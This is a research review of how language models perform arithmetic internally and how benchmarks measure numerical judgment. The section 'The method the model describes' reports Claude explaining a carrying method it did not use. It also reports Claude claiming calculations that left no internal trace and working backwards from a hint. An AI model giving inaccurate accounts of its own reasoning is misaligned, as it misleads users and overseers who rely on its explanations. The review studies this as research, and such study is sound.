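| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

The other dials are needed because the last dial's positions are only 3.6° apart. If its hand is 7° off, it points to 93 or 97 instead of 95. The same error on the ten-position dial doesn't change the reading, because its positions are 36° apart. The 100-position dial narrows the answer to a few nearby numbers, and the dials with fewer positions pick the right one.

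Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J by replacing the vector for one number with a helix, a reconstruction built only from size and the four dials. This raised the score of the corresponding answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the original vector and 3.1 for a reconstruction from powers of the number. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. To add two numbers, GPT-J uses attention to bring their helices together. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

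What they couldn't find is how the network gets from two helices to one. They suspect that it uses a trigonometric identity,

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,

but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. For whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the vectors, which suggests that these tasks use other information too.

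#### Size and remainders

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) separates the rough and exact parts of the calculation. The researchers trained GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to add numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% right on pairs held out of this training, so its accuracy didn't come simply from memorizing the training pairs.

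The researchers treated the network's preferences among possible answers as a sum of waves. A slow wave favours a whole region of numbers, while a fast one favours every second, fifth or tenth number. For 15 + 93, slow waves favour numbers near 108, and fast ones favour even numbers or numbers ending in 8. They then removed slow waves or fast ones, which repeat about every ten numbers or more often, from different parts of the network:

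| Removed from the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% |
| Slow waves, feed-forward blocks | 35.9% |
| Slow waves, attention | 99.1% |
| Fast waves, feed-forward blocks | 98.1% |
| Fast waves, attention | 78.4% |
| Slow waves, both parts | 5.9% |
| Fast waves, both parts | 27.1% |

With slow waves removed from the feed-forward blocks, the model usually got the last digit right but missed the sum by 10, 50 or 100. With fast waves removed from attention, it missed by less than 6. The feed-forward blocks therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines the last digit.

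The model had learned the waves from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition alone, it developed no fast waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version trained in this way got 54% right, but it got 100% when they gave it the number vectors from a model trained on ordinary text. Exposure to numbers in prices, dates and page references had evidently produced vectors that made exact addition much easier to learn.

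Those representations reflect how people write numbers as well as the numbers themselves. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained on addition in different bases. In base 10, probes could perfectly read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they could do the same for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than guessing. Whether a number is even doesn't depend on the base, and in base 16 the last digit shows it, but the model hadn't learned to represent it. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that 10 and 15 split into factors with nothing in common (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), while 16 does not.

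#### Rules or a method

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 detects size, and one that responds to even numbers detects a remainder. The bag of heuristics and the helix may therefore be partly two descriptions of the same thing. An answer's rough size and exact last digit are enough to identify it, and many imprecise detectors can provide both without following a sequence of steps. The main disagreement is about reliability, because a rule with exceptions isn't fully general even if it works on most numbers.

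Size and remainders are properties of numbers, so activity that encodes them captures more than which digits tend to appear together. People also combine partial methods based on size and remainders, such as estimating a product and checking its last digit. An estimate would have helped many of the Taiwanese pupils who placed a decimal point without considering the size of the product.

### Two paths to 36 + 59

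Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers looked for "features", patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property, and traced how these affect one another. When the model answers 36 + 59 without written working, two paths run in parallel:

1. **The approximate path** registers a number near 36 and another near 60, and concludes that the sum is somewhere near 92.
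2. **The last-digit path** registers a number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The nearest numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95. Since 95 is closer, the two paths together give the right answer. The last-digit path works like the table of single-digit sums that children memorise. Neither path has a separate step for carrying the 1, so the estimate must be accurate enough to favour 95 over 85.

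If the estimate were too low, the model would answer 85, as would a pupil who forgot to carry. An answer that looks like a carrying error is therefore weak evidence that the model was carrying. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a sum wrong, they were always off by a multiple of 10, and suggested that these models also combine an estimate of the sum's size with its remainders. But forgetting to carry in column addition would produce such errors too.

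The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active outside arithmetic questions, where a memorised answer to "36 + 59" couldn't help. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

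Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it reports may be artifacts of its tools.

#### The method the model describes

After answering 95, Claude explained that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, but it doesn't match the calculation the researchers traced. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing it without written steps.

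Zhang's theory of comprehension without competence predicts this kind of separation. However, the example is only one simple sum, and people misreport their methods too, as Siegler and Stern's second-graders did. A false report doesn't show that the child or the model fails to understand addition, but it does make an explanation given afterwards poor evidence of how a solver reached the answer.

Working written before the answer is more useful, but it isn't always an accurate record either. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, Anthropic found that the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64, was also present in its internal activity. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards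 from the hint.

Written shortcuts also may not show how a model got its answer. A model that can compute 98 × 14 = 1,372 in one step could write 1,400 − 28 or 392 + 980 before giving an answer it already had. The judge in *SenseMath* would then classify the written steps correctly without identifying the method the model used.

### The same machinery for different problems

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. A model that relied only on familiar strings of digits would instead need separate patterns for each way of asking a question. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Interventions showed that it uses this ordinary base-10 addition even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle go halfway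 round from August to February.

This is good evidence of a reusable method. The model also represented the months as a circle, which suited the problem better, but it didn't use the circle to calculate, although counting past December isn't much harder than going round the circle.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared circuits, the sets of connections that matter most for each task, in five models with up to eight billion parameters. The circuits for calculating 2 * 1 + 3 and "two times one plus three" were similar, but the models used a different circuit to spell out 2 * 1 + 3 without calculating it. The arithmetic circuits were largely separate from those for grammar and vocabulary.

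The models therefore seem to have machinery for calculation that doesn't depend on whether a number appears as a digit or a word. But both forms are common in training text, so this finding doesn't explain how a model would handle the unfamiliar letter code that Yan, Lu and colleagues used. It also doesn't test Zhang's theory, because Kisako and colleagues compared calculation with tasks such as choosing "is" or "are", not with explaining how to calculate.

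#### Which number goes where

A model also has to know the position of each number, because 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks combine each element (a "filler") with its position (a "role"). They approximate the network's vector by

*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *f*ᵢ is the vector for a filler and *r*ᵢ the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, the first position is (1, 0), the second is (0, 1) and each number stands for itself. Then 4 − 7 becomes 4 × (1, 0) + 7 × (0, 1) = (4, 7), and 7 − 4 becomes (7, 4). Simply adding the numbers would give 11 for both.

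McCoy and colleagues found this kind of structure in seven language models and studied one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, most closely, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. When they replaced the network's own vectors with ones calculated from the formula, its behaviour changed little. When they edited the structure to move "clever" from the subject of a sentence to the object, for example, a network behaved as if it had been given the altered sentence.

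The last two numbers nearly cancel in 71 + 28 − 27 but not in 71 + 28 + 27. To see this, a solver needs information about position. It must also compare 28 with 27 and recognise that their closeness makes the first calculation easier. A vector that records the position of each number provides the information needed for this comparison, but the solver still has to make it.

For some operations, a solver can also ignore the order of the inputs. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lin and Wu (2024) trained models on addition modulo *n* and on an invented operation whose answers were random but stayed the same when the inputs were swapped. Because the invented operation's answers were random, a model that had seen the inputs in one order couldn't calculate the answer for another. The training set also included operations for which order mattered, so the models couldn't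 succeed by always ignoring it. Chang and colleagues report that the models learned the property and applied it to new arrangements. Networks can therefore learn that order doesn't matter for a particular operation, but we can't tell from this experiment whether models trained on ordinary text have learned this about addition.

### Calculating with structure and choosing a method

A model could use the dials to detect that 98 is close to 100. On the dial with 100 positions, 98 is two steps before the top and 73 is 27 steps before it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found this dial in Llama-3.1-8B, so the model's activity may well contain the information that separates 98 × 14 from 73 × 14. Yet when Zhuang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether a shortcut would work, it answered yes almost as often for control items as for strong ones.

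A model can evidently use the structure of numbers to calculate without using it to judge methods. The internal evidence therefore counts against the view that models only reproduce patterns of digits, but it is much less informative about structural competence.

Most of these experiments also use small open models that answer in one step, with numbers short enough to fit in a single token. GPT-2-XL and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS-20b are exceptions, but they are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which usually write long working before they answer. One-step calculations still matter because written working consists of small steps, such as 8 × 4, that the model must do internally, but they don't explain why the model writes one series of steps rather than another.

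*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026) did find two methods in the same model. The researchers trained a network with 86 million parameters on written solutions in Indonesian that followed GASING, a teaching method that works from left to right, the order in which a language model writes. The model got more than 80% of new problems right. To see which written steps it relied on, the researchers blocked its attention to earlier parts of the solution and measured how much harder the later parts became to predict. From these tests and from probes, they conclude that the model first learned the written procedure and later developed a kind of mental arithmetic, in which it retrieved intermediate results without working through every step.

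Retrieving a result from memory differs from a shortcut such as computing 98 × 14 as 1,400 − 28, which relies on 98 being close to 100. None of these studies examined a model's internal activity while it chose between such a shortcut and the standard method, and apparently no other published experiment has either. With existing tools, a researcher could record a model's activity just before it starts to write a solution to 98 × 14, then insert the part that encodes closeness to 100 while the model works on 73 × 14. If the model began to rewrite 73 as 100 − 27, that would show that its choice of method depends on that information. If it still multiplied in columns, the researcher could try the same change on a model that uses the shortcut for 98 × 14 more consistently.

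## Whether stronger models and training close the gap

The main evidence that models misjudge shortcuts comes from *SenseMath*, in which Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five are far behind the best models of late 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests on reasoning models or current frontier models, and the project's website lists only the original five. The near-zero judgment scores could therefore be out of date.

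Related results on newer models are mixed. When Ran and colleagues altered textbook problems so that the usual method failed, GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them with extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning, on riddles whose trick had been removed. The models still looked for a trick in half of them. Neither test involved arithmetic shortcuts, and the results may differ mainly because only GPT-5.5 could reason before answering.

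### The Game of 24

An older claim about number sense shows how quickly such results can go out of date. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) gave models 75 questions that one can solve with a known procedure, covering basic arithmetic, operations such as logarithms, and whether a number is prime. Another 25 questions were rounds of the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers, using each number once and any of the four basic operations. For 2, 4, 6 and 6, one answer is (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. A player might find it by setting aside a 6 and noticing that the other three numbers must then make 4.

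The five models averaged between 74% and 95% on the first three sets and between 11% and 73% on the game. OpenAI's o1 scored 73%, and no other model solved half of the games. The paper appeared in September 2025, but these tests took place between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (Rahman, 2025), an earlier report of the same tests, also reports that o1 solved 27% of a set of 25 harder games.

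In June 2025, Rahman and Mishra tried three newer reasoning models and told them not to use code:

| Model | Easier games | Harder games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| OpenAI o3 | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 32% |

The most common mistake was to declare that a game had no solution, although all of them had one. One of the harder games is 4, 4, 7 and 7, where the answer is

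(4 − 4/7) × 7 = 28 − 4 = 24.

This uses the distributive law, as the shortcut for 98 × 14 does, and a player who considers only whole numbers will miss it. The harder set contains only 22 different games, though, because it lists three of them twice.

Rahman and Mishra conclude that the models' numerical reasoning is closer to pattern-matching than to flexible thought. But the game also tests how thoroughly a model searches. A player can choose any two of the four numbers and combine them in at most six ways (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients). That gives at most 36 first steps, 18 second steps and 6 third steps, or 3,888 sequences. A simple program can try them all without any number sense. A model that gives up early may therefore be bad at organising a search, and even a model that solves every game may just be thorough.

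Later results suggest that much of the problem was organising the search for a solution. In *MDToC* (2025), GPT-4o solved 10% of games when asked directly and 88–90% when software made it explore and compare partial solutions. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a method working forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24 solved 100%. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is older than every model in the table except DeepSeek R1, reached 99.2% with another added procedure. The sets of games differed, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Rahman and Mishra's.

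Models have also improved at other puzzles that require search. According to *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models released before late 2024 solved almost none of its puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 3%, and scores rose sharply from around November 2025. The failures that Rahman and Mishra found are therefore a poor guide to current models. But high scores on the game would show that a model has number sense only if it found the answers by recognizing how the numbers were related.

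### Knowing many methods and choosing one

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models than Zhuang and colleagues did. They took 80 problems from American mathematics competitions and collected the solutions that people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, an online community. They sorted these solutions into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. They then asked four models to solve each problem once, and separately to solve it in as many different ways as possible.

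| Model | Problems solved when asked for one solution | Different valid strategies | Human strategies found | Strategies not in the human set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 of 80 | 184 | 150 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 of 80 | 152 | 128 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 of 80 | 151 | 130 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 of 80 | 110 | 100 | 10 |

One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. A solver can count the towers separately for each colour of the cube left out, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. A neater way is to notice that the ninth cube can always go on top. Every tower of eight therefore matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and there are

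9! / (2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260

of those. Gemini found this solution, which depends on seeing the structure of the problem.

Every model found fewer than the 217 strategies in the human reference set, and Yang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy hides a lack of flexibility. But the reference set pools the work of many people, none of whom produced all 217 strategies. Each person may have posted only the solution they were proudest of, whereas each model had one attempt. When the four models are pooled in the same way, the shortfall disappears, because together they found 225 strategies, 175 from the human set and 50 others.

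Two further attempts at 20 of the problems also raised the models' combined total from 144 strategies to 177. But Gemini, the best model, still found only 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems after three attempts, so the gap for a single model isn't just bad luck on one try. Some of the human solutions may have been in the models' training text, which would make their coverage look better than it is.

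The counts depend on how the coders distinguished one strategy from another. For the cube problem, GPT-5.4 started from all 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracted those that used too many of one colour. The coders grouped this with adding up the three cases, but another coder might have counted it as a separate strategy. Yang and colleagues also ignore differences in algebraic manipulation and the order of calculation. By that standard, calculating 98 × 14 as 1,400 − 28 or as 392 + 980 might count as the same strategy.

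A long list of strategies also doesn't show that a model would choose the right one. Someone could describe five ways to multiply 98 by 14 and still use column multiplication every time. In the study, Claude solved fewer problems when asked for several strategies, 69 instead of 76. Yang and colleagues used the single solutions mainly to measure accuracy. Checking which strategy each model chose in those solutions, and whether a much shorter one existed, would come closer to testing its judgment.

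Some evidence suggests that models adapt their methods to the problem. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), DeepSeek and Qwen models had to work out which variables explained the results of a series of trials. With fewer than about four candidate variables, they mostly checked every possible pair. With more, they switched to eliminating candidates one trial at a time, which is more efficient when there are many pairs. Models without training in long reasoning made the same switch. Nobody told the models which method suited which size, so this is a better sign of judgment than a list of strategies. However, the number of candidates is easy to see, while noticing that 98 suits a shortcut takes a closer look.

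### Training on shortcut solutions

Zhuang and colleagues also tried to teach number sense to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 problems from MATH. They paired shortcut solutions written by GPT-5.1 with longer step-by-step solutions. In one version, they trained the models to prefer the shortcut solution in each pair, and in another, the longer one. In other versions, they trained the models to imitate the solutions, and some versions combined both styles.

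They then tested the models on 200 other MATH problems. These are some of the results, with the shortcut usage rate in brackets:

| Model and training | Step-by-step prompt | Number-sense prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 64.5% (10.0%) | 65.0% (36.5%) |
| Qwen3-8B, shortcuts preferred | 67.0% (11.5%) | 64.0% (33.5%) |
| Qwen3-8B, step-by-step preferred | 66.0% (8.5%) | 60.0% (34.5%) |
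| Qwen3-8B, combined preference training | 62.5% (11.0%) | 68.0% (23.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 21.5% (5.5%) | 15.5% (44.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shortcuts preferred | 22.5% (3.5%) | 17.0% (48.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step preferred | 18.5% (4.5%) | 17.0% (51.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitating both styles | 37.5% (4.0%) | 31.5% (16.0%) |

Zhuang and colleagues highlight Qwen3-8B's rise from 65% to 68% under the number-sense prompt, a gain of six correct answers out of 200. This was the best of several versions, and it gave four fewer correct answers under the step-by-step prompt. Differences this small can appear by chance. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran the same systems 30 times on the same tasks and found that scores varied between runs even at temperature 0.

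Shortcuts can't explain Llama-3.1-8B's large gain of 16 points under the step-by-step prompt, because the model used them in 5.5% of its solutions before training and 4.0% afterwards. Under the number-sense prompt, its accuracy doubled while its shortcut rate fell from 44.5% to 16%. The model seems to have become better at solving these problems in general, perhaps because it had seen two worked solutions to each training problem.

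The training didn't reliably teach the models a shortcut style either. Under the step-by-step prompt, no version of the training changed either model's shortcut rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. Under the number-sense prompt, training on both styles made the shortcut rate much lower, reducing it to 22–24% for Qwen3-8B and 12–16% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B also used shortcuts slightly more often when trained to prefer step-by-step solutions than when trained to prefer shortcuts.

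The training is even less likely to have improved the models' judgment about when to use a shortcut. Zhuang and colleagues found that about two-thirds of a standard set of 500 MATH problems required full computation. If the training problems were similar, a model trained to prefer the shortcut solution every time saw no examples of when to avoid one. To teach judgment, the training would have to favor the shortcut for 98 × 14 and column multiplication for 73 × 14. The researchers measured accuracy, shortcut use and length on the 200 problems, and checked that the models didn't get much worse at general tests of knowledge and reasoning. They didn't repeat the questions about whether a shortcut applies, so the experiment can't show whether training closes that gap.

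### Training models to choose a method

A more direct experiment shows that a small model can learn to match a method to a problem. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with eleven numbers, 0 to 10, where counting past 10 returns to 0. They scrambled the names of the numbers so the model couldn't rely on familiar sums.

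Some problems required finding the result from a starting number and a list of operations. For example, in arithmetic modulo 11, starting with 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 10, then 9, then 3. These problems are easiest to solve by working forwards. Others required finding the starting number from the result, which is easiest to do by working backwards and undoing each operation. Either method can solve either kind of problem, but the less natural one involves setting up and solving an equation.

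The researchers first trained the model on worked solutions that used the two methods at random, after which it solved about 80% of problems with two to five operations. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer. On problems with six to nine operations, the model reached at least 95% accuracy, mainly because it learned to work forwards on the first kind of problem and backwards on the second. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 60% or 50%, and none discovered the other method on its own.

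So rewarding correct answers can train a model to choose between methods it can already use. It worked here because the less suitable method often led to mistakes. On short problems, models that could use only one method got 55–65% right on the kind suited to the other method. With 98 × 14, a strong model gets 1,372 either way, so a reward for accuracy doesn't favor the shortcut. The two kinds of problem were also worded differently, with one asking for "the result" and the other for *x*, so the model could have chosen its method from the wording alone. It couldn't do that for 98 × 14 and 73 × 14.

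Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Strategies*, reward the choice of method separately. (This is a different Zhang from the author of *Comprehension Without Competence*.) Their models write a short plan before solving a problem, and a second model scores the plan without seeing the solution. They define the value of a strategy *s* for a problem *x* as

*q*(*x*, *s*) = P(correct | *x*, *s*),

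the probability that a particular model will reach the right answer if it follows that strategy. To estimate this, they had a model write eight plans for each problem and try each plan 24 times. During training, a good plan earned extra reward only if the final answer was also correct.

Training with a reward for plans raised the average accuracy of three small models on four competition tests by 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points over the same training without that reward. The second model's scores weakly predicted whether a plan would lead to the right answer. One of the trained models reached the right answer with 80.9% of the plans scored in the top fifth and 77.1% of those in the bottom fifth.

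This training teaches a kind of judgment, but its standard is reliability rather than insight. If a model never makes a mistake in column multiplication, that method is as good by this standard as the shortcut 1,400 − 28 for calculating 98 × 14. If the model sometimes makes mistakes when subtracting, column multiplication is better. That may be the right choice for the model, even if a teacher would prefer the shortcut. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that a strategy that appears in successful solutions may not work for a model told to use it.

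A reward could also take effort into account. In *Plan Before Solving*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) scored methods on correctness, the quality of the working, and speed and length. They trained a small separate model to pick a method for each problem, which improved average accuracy by 0.9 to 7.6 points over the best single method. The methods were written reasoning, code, other tools and combining several answers, but the same approach could work for arithmetic shortcuts. It would improve the system's choices, but it would not show that the model doing the arithmetic had better judgment.

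### Research mathematics

In October and November 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in research mathematics. This is strong evidence of structural reasoning somewhere in these systems, because a proof has to work for every case it covers and no known procedure led to the answers. If one had, mathematicians would already have used it. These results make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat procedures from their training text.

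But these results don't measure how reliably a model judges shortcuts in everyday arithmetic. One reason is that a system can make many attempts at a proof and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

A pupil who asks a model for help with 98 × 14 usually sees only one attempt, and a model can fail on one attempt at a question it solves on another. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered correctly in 52% of 2,000 attempts at 100 hard mathematics questions, but solved 75 of the questions at least once. Newer models have become more reliable as well as more capable. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of the same questions correctly with a single attempt at each.

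Success on hard problems also doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of 2025, were among those that misaligned digits and missed carries in very long sums.

Shortcuts may even be less necessary for AI systems, since a tedious strategy can be a good choice for a system that doesn't get bored. Scientific American describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research problems for AI and judged the proofs. The models were particularly good at finding obscure references and at repeatedly trying well-known techniques in new places. In one case, according to the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid, a model succeeded with a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had considered but found too tedious to pursue.

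## What accuracy-only leaderboards leave out

On most public rankings of AI models, a correct answer earns full marks even if the model used a tedious method or guessed. Some of the main rankings of late 2026 also record how consistently a model succeeds or how well it argues, but none of those described here compares matched questions such as 98 × 14 and 73 × 14.

### How the main rankings score answers

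Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes an Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as a weighted average of nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. None is a dedicated mathematics test. Four of the nine use pass@1, the share of all attempts that succeed. With five attempts per question, a score of 80% could mean that a model solves each question four times out of five, or that it always solves four-fifths of the questions and never solves the rest.

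Some parts of the index measure more than correct answers. One rewards models for rarely making up facts, and another has judges compare the quality of analysis in office tasks. Outside the index, a test of data analysis uses pass^5, which counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds in all five attempts.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which can be written as

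expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *s* how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini a value of about 142 at its medium reasoning setting. The same model scored 78% on practice papers for an American high-school competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. One value can fit both scores because the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

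Epoch AI calculates its capabilities index (ECI) only from benchmark scores, so two models with the same scores get the same value even if one estimates and the other multiplies in columns. Epoch also calculates a value for mathematics. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with 160 overall. Epoch acknowledges that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks.

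In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) rank models on new mathematics competitions, whose problems can't have been in the training text of models released earlier. They point out that common benchmarks don't test proofs. Their leaderboard shows how many of four attempts succeeded on each problem, so readers can distinguish a model that always solves the same half of the problems from one that solves every problem half the time.

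According to AIMS's *MathArena*, a data page from a Stanford laboratory, judges grade written proofs criterion by criterion. A proof's mark depends on whether the steps justify the conclusion, so it is a closer measure of structural competence than a mark for an answer. It still doesn't show whether a model can tell which problems suit a method. AIMS's *MathArena Platform* contains the full text of models' attempts at newer problems, so other researchers could classify the methods used.

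### Similar scores on word problems

Barman and colleagues, who used the plus and quus argument to question what correct answers prove, also measured differences that similar scores can hide. They paired each of 214 word problems from GSM8K with a new problem of the same structure. In one original, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each.

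Ten models solved the new problems directly. Separately, they had to write a general expression for the original problem and apply it to the new numbers. In this example, the expression is (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, which gives 205 × 17 = 3,485.

| Model | Solved the new problem directly | Solved it through their own expression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% |

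A ranking by direct answers would show almost none of the difference between the two models. They were three problems apart when they answered directly and 32 apart when they had to use an expression. A two-stage task adds a chance for error, but the larger model solved only 10 fewer problems that way, while the smaller one solved 39 fewer.

The test covers only part of the ability to see a problem's structure. Barman and colleagues told the models which quantity each letter stood for, so the models didn't have to decide which quantities mattered. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct expression for 191 problems and solved 181 of their partners. Its other five correct answers must have been to partners of problems where its expression was marked wrong, so even in this test a right answer didn't always depend on a valid expression.

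With numbers of up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 86.9% to 43.5%. It scored only slightly higher, 45.3%, when it received the same labelled quantities and could solve the problem directly. So the long arithmetic caused most of the drop, and having to write an expression caused very little. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote correct expressions for more than 85% of the original problems. In these cases, accuracy understates how well the models identified the problems' structure.

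On 190 simpler addition and subtraction problems, Qwen3-8B gave the right number 90% of the time but the right formula only 65% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the marking, which required an exact match to the expected formula, so a model could lose the mark for an equivalent one.

Accuracy also depends on how much a model may write, so a single score can badly mislead. In another test, Barman and colleagues spelled out calculations of one to five operations, such as doubling a number or multiplying two numbers. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6% of the single operations right, and at that rate it should get five in a row right about 98% of the time. It got 97.2% of the calculations right when the prompt asked for intermediate results, but 27.5% when the prompt asked only for the answer.

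### Right answers with the wrong working

Barman and colleagues checked models' working more closely, using 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on a line. The prompt stated the rule to use and asked for the calculation. The correct answer was yes for half the questions, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer with sound working |
|---|---|---|
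| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4% | 17.6% |

Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2-32B differ by less than 5 points in their scores for correct answers, but by 44 points in their scores for working. Qwen3-32B's correct answers were nearly always supported by sound working, while most of OLMo-2-32B's could be guesses.

The most striking mismatch was in addition. The prompt told the models to add the last digit of each number and the carry, record one digit of the answer, remove the digits they had used, and repeat. At every step, they had to write down the remaining numbers, the carry and the answer so far. For 95 + 17, following the rule means adding 5 and 7, recording 2 and carrying 1. The next step is to add 9, 1 and the carry, which puts a 1 in front of the 2, and writing the last carry in front of that gives 112.

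Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those came with correct steps. An appendix reports no correct execution even under more lenient marking, which is hard to reconcile with 24, but on either count most of the correct answers came with faulty steps. Across all lengths, the model removed the used digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps. It got the carry right in 49.4%, about as often as if it had always written the same carry, and the new digit of the answer right in only 14.2%. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded only zeros as the answer so far, which would have led to 100,000, but then correctly answered 96,460.

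#### A failure to understand or to follow instructions

Qwen3-32B's correct sums show that it has some way to add other than its written steps, so this experiment is poor evidence that it doesn't understand addition. It is much better evidence that the written steps needn't be the source of its answers. Similarly, a pupil told to use an abacus might add in their head and only pretend to use the beads, and the right total would still prove that the pupil can add.

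But the model followed the instruction almost perfectly where it only had to remove digits, and went wrong where it had to add, so ignoring the instruction doesn't fully explain the errors. It can presumably add single digits, since it gets five-digit sums right. Perhaps it couldn't keep following an unfamiliar procedure while writing a long, rigidly formatted record. Its extended thinking was also turned off.

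To find out why a model fails to complete a procedure, a researcher could give it one recorded step and ask only for the next. If the model succeeded, its trouble would be keeping the procedure going, but if it failed, it probably hadn't understood the rule.

The faulty record may even have helped. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 39% of sums right with the rule, compared with 26% when it answered directly and 14% with a step-by-step prompt. Removing one digit at a time may have made the columns easier to line up. Most other results were worse with the rule than with the better of the other two prompts, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% at five digits to zero at 35.

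### Sums longer than those in training

Barman and colleagues also trained several models on sums up to a fixed length and tested them on slightly longer ones. Some versions received extra information about each number's size and digits. Another received markers showing which digits belonged in the same column, but no explanation of carrying.

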